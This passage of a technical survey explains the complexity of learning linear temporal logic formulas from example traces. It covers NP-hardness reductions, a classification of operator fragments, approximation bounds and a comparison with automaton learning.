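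Suppose a nested formula separates the sample. It is true on aaaa, so every letter it requires is an a, and it requires nothing beyond position 4. It is false on aaab, so it must require an a at position 4. The negative word for each element has an a at position 4, so it must have a b at some other required position, which means that the set corresponding to that position contains the element. The sets for these other positions therefore form a cover, and the formula's size determines how many sets the cover has. In the example, no single set covers every element, so no formula of size less than 8 can separate the sample.

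The proof also works with the positive and negative words swapped. If aaaa is negative and the other four words are positive, the formula b ∨ X(b ∨ XXb) separates them, and the same argument shows that learning in LTL(X, ∨) is NP-hard.

### Why larger logics need their own proofs

Hardness in LTL(X, ∧) doesn't imply hardness in every logic that contains X and ∧. A richer logic may have a much smaller separating formula, so a formula within the size limit can exist even when there is no small enough cover. In the set-cover sample, G a is true on aaaa and false on every word that contains a b. It has size 2 and separates every sample that the reduction produces, however hard the set-cover instance.

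F and ∨ don't cause this problem, and Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that the same samples work for LTL(F, X, ∧, ∨). When a sample has only one positive word, ∨ is useless. If that word satisfies φ ∨ ψ, then it satisfies φ or ψ, and we can drop the other. The remaining formula is smaller and still false on all the negative words.

F is useless too. Suppose F φ is true on aaaa because φ is true from position 3, where the rest of the word is aa. A formula built from letters with X, F and ∧ stays true when we add letters to the end of a word, so φ is also true on aaaa and we can delete the F. The resulting formula is smaller, and it still excludes the negative words because φ implies F φ.

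To deal with G, Mascle and colleagues build longer words. They add a long run of a's to each word of the original sample, join all the words into one block with the positive word first, and repeat the block many times to form the new positive word. They make a new negative word by cutting off the beginning of this long word so that the rest starts with one of the original negative words. Because the new words begin as the old ones did, requirements on the first few positions work as before.

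G no longer helps, because each new negative word is a suffix of the positive word, and if G φ is true on a word, it is true on all of its suffixes. F does not help a small formula either. A formula cannot count repetitions beyond its own size, and the block repeats more often than that, so if φ is true somewhere in the positive word, it is also true somewhere in each negative word. A smallest separating formula therefore has the same size as in the original sample.

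### A reduction from SAT for the full logic

The 2021 results left out negation and "until". Hardness doesn't automatically carry over to larger logics, so these results didn't settle whether learning is hard in full LTL. Bordais, Neider and Roy proved that it is in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023), using a separate reduction from 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each with at most three variables or negated variables joined by ∨, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

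Their example has three variables and three clauses:

x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

For each variable xᵢ the reduction uses two propositions, which we can call tᵢ ("xᵢ is true") and fᵢ ("xᵢ is false"). Every trace is infinite and repeats a single set of propositions forever. The sets are as follows:

| Traces | Set that repeats forever |
|---|---|
| Positive, one per clause | {t₁}; {t₂, f₃, f₁}; {f₂, t₃} |
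| Positive, one per variable | {t₁, f₁}; {t₂, f₂}; {t₃, f₃} |
| Negative | the empty set |

The size limit for m variables is 2m − 1, which is 5 here. Making all three variables true satisfies every clause, and the matching formula is t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ t₃. It has size 5, is true on all six positive traces, and is false on the empty trace. If an assignment makes a clause false, its formula is false on that clause's trace. For example, t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ f₃ is false on the trace for the last clause, where only f₂ and t₃ hold.

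In the converse direction, the separating formula may not resemble a list joined by ∨. Bordais, Neider and Roy point out that (t₁ ↔ t₂) → t₃, where ↔ means "if and only if", has size 5 and separates the same sample. To handle such cases, they first remove the temporal operators, because on a trace that never changes, X φ, F φ and G φ are all true exactly when φ is. They then show that the size limit lets each proposition appear only once, and that every remaining formula implies a suitable list joined by ∨.

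A shorter argument uses the fact that a formula cannot distinguish two traces that agree on every proposition it contains. The trace for x₁ differs from the empty trace only in t₁ and f₁, so the formula must contain at least one of these to separate them, and the same holds for every other variable. A formula of size 2m − 1 can contain at most m different propositions, so it contains exactly one per variable, which gives an assignment. The trace for each clause differs from the empty trace only in the propositions of that clause, so the formula must contain at least one of them, and the assignment therefore makes every clause true.

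This proof covers all the usual operators of LTL, including negation and U. It also covers the setting that verification researchers prefer, with infinite traces and several propositions at each position. It measures a formula's size by the number of distinct subformulas instead of tree nodes. Bordais, Neider and Roy then extend the result to computation tree logic (CTL), which describes systems whose future can branch. Each example given to a CTL learner is a model of a whole system rather than a single run.

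However, the number of propositions grows with the number of variables, whereas the set-cover proof needs only two letters. Since nothing changes over time in these traces, the proof is about small propositional formulas. It shows that learning formulas in full LTL is NP-hard, but the hardness comes from the propositional part of the logic rather than the temporal operators.

Mascle and colleagues use a similar idea for finite words, in logics with F and ∨. The two committees above become the positive words 12bb and bb34, where b replaces everyone who isn't on the committee. The only negative word is bbbb. The formula F(1 ∨ 3) separates them and has size 4. Each person adds two nodes instead of three, because a single F serves the whole group. If a formula without negation contains no letter for any member of some committee, replacing those members with b's cannot make it false, so if it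 is true on the committee's word, it is also true on bbbb. This reduction also needs a new letter for every person.

### Choosing a few observations

All of these proofs encode the same task in different notations. The learner can make many simple observations about the sample, each of which accounts for some of the traces, and must choose the fewest that together account for all of them.

| Logic | One observation | Cost in nodes | What the chosen observations must do |
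|---|---|---|---|
| LTL(F, ∧) | a certain letter occurs | 3 | rule out every negative word |
| LTL(X, ∧) | a certain position carries a | 2 | rule out every negative word |
| Full LTL | a certain proposition holds | 2 | accept every positive trace |

The problem is hard because the observations overlap, so we can't judge one without knowing which others we will choose. Finding and combining them is easy. A program can list all the observations, together with the traces each one accounts for, about as fast as it can read the sample, and the normal forms show how to write any selection as the smallest possible formula.

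For instance, suppose there are six negative words and three observations. The first observation rules out words 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second rules out 1, 2 and 5, and the third rules out 3, 4 and 6. The second and third together rule out all six words. If we start with the first because it rules out the most words, we still need both of the others for words 5 and 6, so we use three observations instead of two. We can try every selection when there are only three observations, but a thousand observations give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ selections. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the smallest selection that rules out every negative word on every instance.

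The F and X samples each have only one positive word, so their difficulty depends on the number of negative words. If one of these samples has three negative words, we never need more than three observations, one for each word. Even with a thousand observations to choose from, there are only about 167 million selections of up to three, which a computer can check quickly. The proofs therefore need samples in which the number of negative words grows with the number of observations. The SAT reduction instead uses one negative word and a growing number of positive ones.

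## Which operators make the problem hard

Mascle and colleagues settle the complexity of learning for all 32 logics that use some subset of the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, including the logic with no operators, whose only formulas are single letters. Learning is NP-complete if the logic contains both X and ∧, X and ∨, F and ∧, or G and ∨, even when the alphabet has only two or three letters. For every other logic, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest separating formula if the alphabet is fixed in advance.

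| Operators | Number of logics | Fixed alphabet | Alphabet part of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of F, G and X, without ∧ or ∨ | 8 | polynomial | polynomial |
| ∧, ∨ or both, and nothing else | 3 | polynomial | polynomial |
| G and ∧ | 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| F and ∨ | 1 | polynomial | NP-complete |
| X with ∧ or ∨, and any others | 12 | NP-complete from two letters | NP-complete |
| F with ∧, or G with ∨, without X | 7 | NP-complete from three letters | NP-complete |

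F(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to F φ ∨ F ψ, so nesting F and ∨ adds no new meanings. The same is true of G and ∧. But nesting F with ∧, or G with ∨, can add new meanings. F(a ∧ F b) requires a b at or after some a, while F a ∧ F b allows them in any order, and G(a ∨ G b) is true on aabb while G a ∨ G b is not. X distributes over both ∧ and ∨, but it still makes the problem hard because it lets a formula refer to each position separately, so there are many observations to choose from in a long word.

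The logic with F and ∨ is the only one whose difficulty depends on whether the alphabet is fixed. Each of its formulas is equivalent to a list of facts joined by ∨, where each fact is either "the first letter is a" or "a occurs somewhere". Three letters give six facts and at most 64 combinations, however long the words are. The problem is therefore polynomial for a fixed alphabet, though the constant can be huge. With 26 letters, there are 2⁵² combinations, or about 4.5 quadrillion. If the alphabet can grow with the sample, so can the number of facts, and the earlier reduction with one letter per person applies.

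The classification covers only formulas without negation. In the logic with G and ∧, every satisfiable formula is equivalent to a letter a or to Ga, so a learner has only two candidates per letter. This would fail if formulas could use negated letters, because G¬a ∧ G¬b ("neither a nor b ever occurs") has no such short equivalent.

### Formulas without "and" or "or"

In the logic with F, G and X, every formula is a string of operators in front of one letter. There are about 3.5 billion strings of 20 operators, but on finite words nearly all of them are redundant:

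- FX φ is equivalent to XF φ, so an X can move to the front past an F.
- GX φ is never true, because X φ fails at the last position.
- FF φ is equivalent to F φ, and GG φ to G φ.
- FG φ and GF φ are equivalent, as we saw earlier, so any longer mixture of F and G reduces to FG.

For example, FXFX a becomes XXF a. Every satisfiable formula reduces to some number of X's followed by a, F a, G a or FG a, for some letter a. If no word has more than ℓ letters, we can ignore formulas with ℓ or more X's, since they are false on every word. That leaves at most 4ℓ candidates per letter, or 12,000 for words of up to 1,000 letters over a, b and c.

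None of these rewriting steps makes a formula larger, so if any formula separates the sample, one of the smallest that does is among the candidates. The learner tests the candidates in order of size and outputs the first that separates the sample. Take P = {ab, aab} and N = {ba, aba}. No formula of size 1 or 2 separates P from N, and the only candidate of size 3 that does is FG b, which means that the word ends in b.

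Learning formulas in this logic is easy because each formula expresses a single fact, and a learner can try every fact. The problems in the previous section were hard because the learner had to choose a small set of facts.

### Why the problem is in NP

NP-completeness also requires every "yes" answer to have a short proof. The obvious proof is a separating formula of size at most k. When k is written in binary, such a formula can be far too long, so this proof would fail if some samples had only very large separating formulas.

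Mascle and colleagues rule this out for all 32 logics by proving what they call the short formula property. It means that if any formula of the logic separates a sample, then so does one whose size is below a fixed polynomial in the size of the sample and the alphabet. Raising k beyond this bound can't change the answer, so we can lower any larger k to the bound, and a formula within the new limit is short enough to serve as a proof.

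The argument is simplest for X and ∧. Suppose a formula of any size separates a sample with n negative words, and no word is longer than ℓ. As we saw, the formula amounts to a list of positions and the letters required there. For each negative word, we keep one requirement that the word violates, and we drop the rest. Every positive word still satisfies the remaining requirements, and every negative word still violates at least one. At most n requirements remain, all at position ℓ or earlier, so the nested formula has size at most ℓ + 2(n − 1). For 100 negative words and a maximum word length of 1,000 letters, this bound is 1,198.

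The same idea works when F and G are also available. For each negative word, Mascle and colleagues find a simple formula that follows from the original formula but is false on that word. Joining these with ∧ gives a separating formula of size less than nℓ(ℓ + 3). If the logic has ∨ instead of ∧, they find for each positive word a simple formula that is true on that word and implies the original, then join these with ∨. This case is harder because G doesn't distribute over ∨, and it has a larger bound of n(7ℓ³ + 2). For logics with both connectives, they build a separating formula directly from the words, much like the spelled-out formulas from earlier.

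Mascle and colleagues leave out "until" (U). They list as open whether learning is NP-complete when U is added to all five operators, and consider it unclear whether short formulas still exist. Part of the answer follows from their arguments. If a formula without negation is true on a word, it stays true when we repeat the last letter. This still holds with U, because the repetition preserves the position where the right-hand side became true and all the positions before it. The spelled-out formula therefore separates every sample that any formula of this logic separates, and it is short, so the problem is in NP. The reduction for F and ∨ also still works with U, so the problem is NP-complete when the alphabet is part of the input. Whether it is hard over a fixed alphabet remains open.

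Bordais and Neider prove a weaker bound that holds for every fragment of LTL, including those with U and negation. If a fragment contains a formula that separates a sample with n positions in total, it contains one with at most 2ⁿ distinct subformulas. This is because, when two subformulas of a separating formula are true at exactly the same positions, we can replace one with the other and the whole formula still separates the sample. Once we have removed all such duplicates, each remaining subformula is true at a different set of positions, and there are only 2ⁿ such sets.

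For P = {ab} and N = {aab}, this bound is 2⁵ = 32, although the smallest separating formula has size 2. A learner that tries formulas in order of size can stop at the bound and report that no separating formula exists. However, an exponential bound is too large to show that the problem is in NP when k is written in binary.

For infinite repeating traces, Bordais and Neider note that full LTL has a polynomial bound on formula size, but they also find a fragment with a lower bound that almost matches the exponential upper bound. A fragment can need much larger formulas because it may lack the operators that would express the same distinction briefly. These bounds don't affect membership in NP if k is written in unary, as it is in the work of Bordais and colleagues.

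### Hardness with three letters

The first reduction for F and ∧ gave each person a letter. To use only the letters a, b and c, Mascle and colleagues instead give each person a block of the word. Each block is made of repeated copies of ab, with a c before, between and after the blocks. In the positive word, every block has M + 1 copies of ab. Each committee again gets a negative word, in which its members' blocks have only M copies.

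The construction uses M = 14 for the earlier committees {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The table shows how many copies of ab each block contains.

| Word | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive word | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Negative, committee {1, 2} | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Negative, committee {3, 4} | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

To exclude the first negative word, a formula must detect that block 1 or block 2 is too short. Without X, this is expensive, because the formula has to list the letters of a block one after another. For the hitting set {1, 3}, we can use the chain F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ …)) whose letters spell

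c(ab)¹⁵ c ab c(ab)¹⁵ c ab c.

The positive word contains these letters in this order, so it satisfies the chain. The first negative word doesn't, because it has five c's, as does the chain, so each c of the chain must match the corresponding c of the word, and 15 copies of ab would then have to fit into a block with 14. The second negative word fails in the same way at block 3. The chain still needs one ab in each of blocks 2 and 4 because F includes the present position, so two c's in a row could both match the same c in the word.

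A chain with p letters has size 3p − 1. With m people, k of them chosen, the chain has m + 1 c's, 2(M + 1) letters for each chosen person and two for each of the others. This gives size

3(m + 1 + 2(M + 1)k + 2(m − k)) − 1 = 6kM + 9m + 2,

which is 206 in the example.

The reduction works only if no other formula is much smaller. Without G, we can prove this with the chain normal form. A block with M copies of ab contains every alternating sequence of a's and b's with up to 2M − 1 letters. If a chain used fewer than 2M letters in the block of every member of a committee, it would therefore also be true on that committee's negative word. So for each committee, the chain must use at least 2M letters in some member's block. The people in whose blocks it uses that many letters form a hitting set. If the smallest hitting set has k people, the chain has at least 2Mk letters, so its size is at least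 6Mk − 2.

This normal form isn't available for formulas with G, so Mascle and colleagues take a separating formula apart one operator at a time. At each stage they estimate how large a formula is still needed to separate the remaining parts of the words, and prove that no step lowers this estimate by more than the number of nodes it uses. The resulting bound, 6(M − 1)k, is slightly lower but also holds for formulas with G and negation.

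For four people and M = 14, the two bounds give these ranges:

| Smallest hitting set | Smallest formula has at least | Smallest formula has at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 78 nodes | 122 nodes |
| 2 people | 156 nodes | 206 nodes |
| 3 people | 234 nodes | 290 nodes |

The ranges don't overlap, so we can tell the size of the smallest hitting set from the size of the smallest formula. To check whether two people are enough, we set the limit to 206 nodes. If they aren't, every separating formula has at least 234 nodes.

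The ranges don't overlap because M is large. Each extra person adds about 6M nodes, which must exceed the 9m + 2 nodes that the chain needs anyway. With M = 2, the range would be 6 to 50 for one person and 12 to 62 for two, so we could learn little from the size of the formula. Mascle and colleagues choose M = 3m + 2. The lower bound for k + 1 people then exceeds the upper bound for k people by 9m + 4 − 6k, which is positive whenever k is less than m.

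The smaller alphabet makes the words longer. For 100 people, the positive word has 60,701 letters, compared with 101 in the earlier reduction. The length is still polynomial, so the proof is valid, but the hard samples it produces are large.

Swapping the positive and negative labels on the same words proves hardness for G and ∨. The blocks must be longer, with M = 2m². Without negation, "not a" becomes b ∨ c, and the formula has to locate the block of each chosen person separately, which adds about 8m nodes per person.

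### Letters and sets of propositions

In LTL(∧, ∨), whether a word satisfies a formula depends only on the word's first letter. If a positive and a negative word begin with the same letter, no formula separates them. Otherwise, the smallest separating formula joins the first letters of the positive words with ∨. Each of these letters is needed, because without it the formula would be false on the positive words that begin with it. The learner therefore has no choices to make, and the problem is easy even with a large alphabet.

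This changes when a position can carry several propositions at once. Let pᵢ stand for person i, and use traces with a single position:

- Positive trace: {p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄}. Negative traces: {p₃, p₄} for committee {1, 2}, and {p₁, p₂} for committee {3, 4}.
- The formula p₁ ∧ p₃ separates them because {1, 3} is a hitting set.

The converse follows as in the earlier SAT reduction, because every separating formula must contain the proposition of at least one member of each committee, and a formula of size 2k − 1 contains at most k propositions. The hardness again does not depend on how the traces change over time.

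Whether the hardness is temporal therefore depends on whether the trace length or the number of propositions grows. With two propositions, one can make only 16 different statements about a single position, too few to encode a large hitting-set instance. The proofs for two or three letters have to use time, because their many observations come from many positions or blocks. They also apply to traces of propositions, with one proposition for each letter. So a learner can face a hard choice between positions in long traces with only three propositions, or an equally hard choice between propositions in single snapshots with hundreds of them.

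### Until and other binary operators

*The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2025) proves that a single binary operator makes learning NP-hard, whichever of ¬, X, F and G are also available. The binary operators it considers are ten logical connectives, including ∧, ∨, → and ↔, and four temporal operators, including U. This doesn't contradict the easy cases in the table at the start of the section, because the paper's traces carry sets of propositions, and the number of propositions can grow. The paper's traces are also infinite and repeating.

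Most of their reductions use traces that repeat one position forever, as in the SAT reduction from the previous section. On such a trace, "weak until", which is true if φ holds until ψ does or if φ holds forever, means the same as φ ∨ ψ, so the reduction for ∨ also covers weak until. But φ U ψ is true on such a trace exactly when ψ is, so φ has no effect and a formula cannot use U to combine observations. The reduction for U therefore needs traces that change over time. It is also from hitting set, but the construction is more complicated.

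The hardness proof for the connective ↔ needs a reduction from a different problem, and Bordais and colleagues use an NP-complete problem about arithmetic modulo 2. The formula p ↔ (q ↔ r) is true when an even number of its three propositions are false, and the same holds for longer formulas built from ↔. Finding a small separating formula then means finding a few propositions of which an even number are false on every positive trace and an odd number are false on every negative trace.

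None of these results settles whether learning in full LTL is NP-hard over a fixed alphabet. The three-letter theorem of Mascle and colleagues allows negation but neither X nor U, and their two-letter theorem allows X but not negation. The theorem of Bordais and colleagues allows every operator but requires an unbounded number of propositions.

### Limiting the number of binary operators

All of these reductions need formulas with more binary operators as the instances grow. Bordais and colleagues therefore study the case where the maximum number n of logical connectives is fixed in advance, and U and the other binary temporal operators are forbidden. LTL learning can then be done in logarithmic space, with working memory that holds little more than a fixed number of pointers into the input. This also places the problem in P.

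The proof extends the easy case with F, G and X. On infinite traces GX φ can be true, and FG and GF have different meanings, but the X's still move to the front and at most two of the operators F and G remain behind them. Without connectives, the number of candidates is therefore at most proportional to the size limit k times the number of propositions. A formula with n connectives has n + 1 propositions at its leaves, and a run of X's can stand in front of each of these 2n + 1 connectives and propositions. In a crude count, the number of candidates grows like k²ⁿ⁺¹, which is k³ for one connective and k²¹ for ten, so the theorem guarantees a practical algorithm only when n is very small.

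Some useful specifications have few connectives. For instance, the formula FG m → (FG t₁ ∨ FG t₂) has two, and means that if a system eventually settles in mode m, it also settles in one of two target states. The robot's formula G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) also has only two binary operators, but one of them is U, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

In CTL, a logic for systems whose future can branch, learning formulas with X is NP-hard even without any binary operators. Each X comes with a choice between "in some next state" and "in every next state", so a formula with 20 X's and no connectives has about a million versions. Bordais and colleagues prove hardness by using these choices to encode which people belong to a hitting set. In LTL, X involves no such choice because every position has at most one successor.

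## What can still be computed efficiently

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest formula for every sample. But an algorithm might still always find a fairly small formula in polynomial time, or find a smallest formula quickly whenever that formula is short. A fairly small formula is often good enough. As we saw earlier, a learner whose formulas are up to three times the minimal size can still predict labels accurately, though it needs about three times as many traces. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the largest possible ratio of its formula's size to the minimal size.

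### A greedy algorithm for "next" and "and"

Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for LTL(X, ∧) with an approximation ratio of at most 3. A formula of this logic amounts to a list of positions and the letters required there. If it has r requirements and the last is at position p, its size is p + 2(r − 1).

The algorithm first finds the positions at which all the positive words carry the same letter, since a separating formula can't require anything else. For each of these positions, it lists the negative words that the position rules out, which are those that carry a different letter there or end too early. Then it does the following for each L from 1 to the length of the longest word:

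- Consider only positions up to L.
- Repeatedly choose the position that rules out the most remaining negative words.
- Stop when no negative words remain, or give up on this L when there are no positions left.

Finally, it outputs the smallest formula it found for any L.

For example, let the positive word be aaa and the negative words bba, cba, bab, cab, aba and aab.

| Position | Negative words it rules out |
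|---|---|
| 1 | bba, cba, bab, cab |
| 2 | bba, cba, aba |
| 3 | bab, cab, aab |

Only position 3 rules out aab, so L = 1 and L = 2 give no separating formula. With L = 3, the algorithm chooses position 1 first because that position rules out four words, but it still needs positions 2 and 3. It outputs a ∧ X(a ∧ X a), which has size 7. The smallest separating formula is X(a ∧ X a), which has size 5.

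The limit L is there because late positions make the formula larger, as we saw in the set-cover reduction. Without this limit, the greedy algorithm could choose one late position over two early ones that give a much smaller formula.

The proof of the factor 3 is short. Suppose the last requirement of a smallest separating formula is at position L*. The formula's size is then at least L*. When the algorithm tries L = L*, it can choose from all the positions that this formula uses, so it succeeds. It chooses at most L* positions, because there are no more, and none of them is later than L*. The result therefore has size at most

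L* + 2(L* − 1) = 3L* − 2,

which is less than three times the minimum.

This argument doesn't use the greedy choice. We would get the same factor by finding the smallest L that works and requiring every letter on which the positive words agree up to there. The greedy choice adds a second bound. If some w positions together rule out all the remaining negative words, then one of them rules out at least a fraction 1/w of these words, so each greedy step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/w. Mascle and colleagues derive from this that the ratio is also at most 1 + ln n, where n is the number of negative words. This bound is below 3 only for n up to 7, but the greedy choice often helps on larger samples too. For example, if the smallest formula has three requirements, the last at position 100, its size is 104. With 1,000 negative words, at most 1,000 × (2/3)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7 remain after 18 greedy steps,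 so none do. The output therefore has size at most 134, while requiring every agreed letter could give 298.

The same idea works for LTL(X, ∨). The learner collects pairs of a position and a letter such that no negative word has that letter at that position. A position can have several such letters, so the ratio is worse, at 2|Σ| + 1, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet (5 for two letters, 7 for three).

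### How close to the minimum we can get

The factor of 3 might be improvable. Some NP-hard problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a polynomial-time algorithm with ratio 1 + ε. Mascle and colleagues prove that the learning problem for LTL(X, ∧) has no such scheme unless P = NP, even with two letters and one positive word.

Their proof applies the earlier reduction to a special case of set cover, in which every vertex of a graph has exactly three edges and the goal is to find the fewest vertices that together touch every edge. Each vertex becomes a position and each edge becomes a negative word. A graph with 1,000 vertices has 1,500 edges, and each vertex touches only three of them, so at least 500 vertices are needed. If k vertices are enough, there is a separating formula of size 1,001 + 2k. A formula within 1% of the minimal size would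 then give a set of vertices within about 2% of the minimum. So if we could get arbitrarily close to the smallest formula in polynomial time, we could also get arbitrarily close to the smallest set of vertices, which Alimonti and Kann showed is impossible unless P = NP.

The best possible ratio for LTL(X, ∧) is therefore a constant greater than 1 and at most 3, but its exact value is unknown. The lower limit also applies to logics that add any of F, G and ∨ to X and ∧. The earlier construction that extends hardness to these logics leaves the minimal size unchanged, so an approximation scheme for one of them would also give one for the vertex problem.

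When the alphabet is part of the input, LTL(F, ∧) has no efficient approximation within a ratio of (1 − ε) ln n for any ε > 0 unless P = NP, where n is the number of negative words. This also rules out any constant ratio. Dinur and Steurer proved this limit for set cover, which is the hitting set problem in another form. The limit carries over to formulas through the reduction with one letter per person, where the smallest formula has size 3k − 1 and k is the size of the smallest hitting set. A formula that is too large by some factor therefore gives a hitting set that is too large by about the same factor. The logarithm grows slowly, from 6.9 for 1,000 negative words to 13.8 for a million.

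### A withdrawn claim

In their 2021 paper, Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed such a limit for LTL(X, ∧) too. They gave a greedy algorithm with ratio log n and stated that no polynomial-time algorithm could do better unless P = NP. They withdrew this claim in the longer paper with Mascle. If it were true, the algorithm with ratio 3 would imply P = NP, since log n eventually exceeds 3.

The mistake was to treat the number of requirements as the size of the formula. The reduction from set cover shows that the smallest number of required positions is hard to approximate, but the size also includes the last position, which is never less than the number of requirements and can be far greater. Suppose there are 1,000 sets and the smallest cover has 10 of them, but an algorithm finds a cover with 60. That cover is six times as large as the smallest, but the corresponding formulas have sizes 1,001 + 20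 = 1,021 and 1,001 + 120 = 1,121, which differ by less than 10%.

The corrected proof therefore uses graphs with three edges per vertex. Every cover of such a graph contains at least half of the vertices, so the formula size needed to reach the last position can't obscure the difference between a good cover and a bad one. The proof for LTL(F, ∧) never had this problem, because a formula of that logic doesn't have to be longer to reach a later position.

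The 2021 paper made the same claim for LTL(F, X, ∧, ∨), using the same samples. Its proof fails for the same reason, but the claim could still be true.

### What is known for full LTL

In the previous section's reduction with one proposition per person, the smallest LTL formula that separates the traces has size 2k − 1, where k is again the size of the smallest hitting set. The theorem of Dinur and Steurer therefore rules out a ratio of (1 − ε) ln n for full LTL as well, unless P = NP. This argument requires the number of propositions to grow with the sample. With a fixed number, even NP-hardness is open.

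Mascle and colleagues report that nothing is known about what polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee outside LTL(X, ∧) and LTL(X, ∨). The learner can fall back on the spelled-out formula described earlier, but for 100 positive words of 100 letters this formula has 29,999 nodes, when a single letter might have been enough. This is far from the logarithmic limit, and it is not known whether a good approximation algorithm exists for full LTL.

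### Comparison with automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the word according to the state in which it ends. Gold showed that finding an automaton with the fewest states consistent with given examples is NP-hard, and the approximation results are much worse than any known for formulas. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fewer than optᶜ states for any constant c, where opt is the smallest possible number. For example, if the smallest automaton has ten states, a guarantee of opt³ would allow up to 1,000, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even this in general unless P = NP. The result holds for a two-letter alphabet, and also if the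 algorithm may output a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression instead.

*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) showed that a ratio of n^(1−ε) is hard to achieve, where n is the size of the sample. The previous limit was n^(1/14−ε). A learner can get a ratio of about n by building an automaton that stores the sample as a tree, so in the worst case a fast algorithm for automata can do hardly any better than memorising the sample.

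These theorems don't carry over to temporal formulas, because automata and formulas differ too much in size. A short formula may need an automaton with exponentially many states, while a two-state automaton can check whether a word has an even number of a's, which no LTL formula can express. Approximation is easier for formulas than for automata in at least one case, LTL(X, ∧), but this logic can only list letters at fixed positions and so is much weaker than automata. For full LTL, nobody has proved a limit as severe as Pitt and Warmuth's, or found an algorithm that would rule one out.

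### What makes exhaustive search expensive

If we insist on a smallest formula, we can still ask which part of the input makes the search slow. Consider the naive algorithm that tries every formula of size up to k over X, F, G, ∧ and ∨. Each node of a formula carries one of |Σ| + 5 symbols, and there are fewer than 4ᵏ ways to arrange the nodes into a tree. If there are n traces of length at most ℓ, the search takes about

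(4|Σ| + 20)ᵏ · n · ℓ

steps. It evaluates each formula from the rows of bits it has already computed for the formula's parts, so each new formula costs about one step per position in the sample.

With three letters, the first factor is the 32ᵏ from earlier. Because 32ᵏ overcounts the formulas, the table also shows their exact number, rounded for the larger sizes. The last column uses the exact number and assumes 100 traces of 1,000 positions each and a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

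| Size limit k | 32ᵏ | Formulas of size up to k | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 million | 1,731 | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 33 minutes |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 22,000 years |

Doubling the number of traces, or their length, only doubles the time. Raising the size limit from 10 to 11 multiplies it by about seven, so one extra node costs as much as making every trace seven times longer. Long traces are therefore not an obstacle in themselves, as long as a short formula separates them. (Memory can run out sooner than time. If the algorithm keeps all its rows of bits, size 10 already takes about 250 gigabytes. Practical enumerators avoid much of this by discarding formulas that behave identically on the sample.)

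For a fixed alphabet, the running time is some function of k multiplied by the length of the input. A problem is "fixed-parameter tractable" if it can be solved in time that is a function of k times a fixed power of the input length. Such a problem can be easy for small k even when it is NP-hard. This is consistent with the hardness results over two or three letters, because the hard samples in those proofs need large formulas. For example, when the three-letter construction is used to look for five people among 100, the size limit k is 9,962.

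### Many letters make even short formulas hard to find

With one letter per person, the same question about five people among 100 limits the formula's size to 3·5 − 1 = 14, but there are about 75 million groups of five to choose from. With 1,000 people, the limit is still 14, and the number of groups rises to 8.25 trillion.

Mascle and colleagues leave the role of parameters such as formula size for further study, but part of the answer follows from their reduction. Hitting set is known to be W[2]-hard in the size k of the group, which means that, on a widely believed assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input length, for any function f. The reduction to LTL(F, ∧) takes polynomial time and turns a limit of k people into a limit of 3k − 1 nodes. Because the new limit depends only on k, a fixed-parameter algorithm for learning would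 give one for hitting set. So when the alphabet is part of the input, learning in LTL(F, ∧) is W[2]-hard in the size of the formula, and the existence of a short formula doesn't guarantee that we can find it quickly.

The reduction with one proposition per person gives the same conclusion for full LTL, with a limit of 2k − 1 nodes. Exhaustive search still takes polynomial time for any fixed size limit, but the exponent on the number of letters or propositions grows with the limit. The search can therefore be hard even for a formula with a dozen nodes when the traces record hundreds of propositions at each moment.

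### Samples with few traces

For LTL(F, ∧) with one positive word, the problem amounts to finding a shortest word whose letters occur in order, possibly with gaps, in the positive word but in none of the negative words. Fijalkow and Lagarde give an exact algorithm for this case that runs in polynomial time if the number of words is fixed.

The algorithm keeps a pointer in each word and computes the shortest solution from every combination of pointer positions. At each step it can either skip the current letter of the positive word or use that letter and move the pointer in every negative word past the letter's next occurrence. Using a letter rules out any negative word whose remaining part doesn't contain it. In the earlier example with the positive word 01234 and the negative words 034 and 012, using 1 rules out 034, which has no 1. The pointer in 012 moves past its 1, leaving only 2, so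 using 3 next rules out this word as well. The result is 13, which corresponds to the formula F(1 ∧ F 3).

With one positive and two negative words of 100 letters each, there are about a million combinations of pointers. Each further negative word multiplies this by about 100, so ten negative words give about 10²² combinations.

The same method works for one negative word and several positive ones. For a general sample, Fijalkow and Lagarde run it once for each negative word and join the resulting formulas with ∧. None of these formulas is larger than a smallest formula for the whole sample, since that formula also excludes each negative word. With n negative words, the result is therefore at most about n times the minimal size. However, the running time grows exponentially with the number of traces. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve an approximation ratio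 proportional to log n for LTL(F, ∧).

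## Finding a smallest formula with a SAT solver

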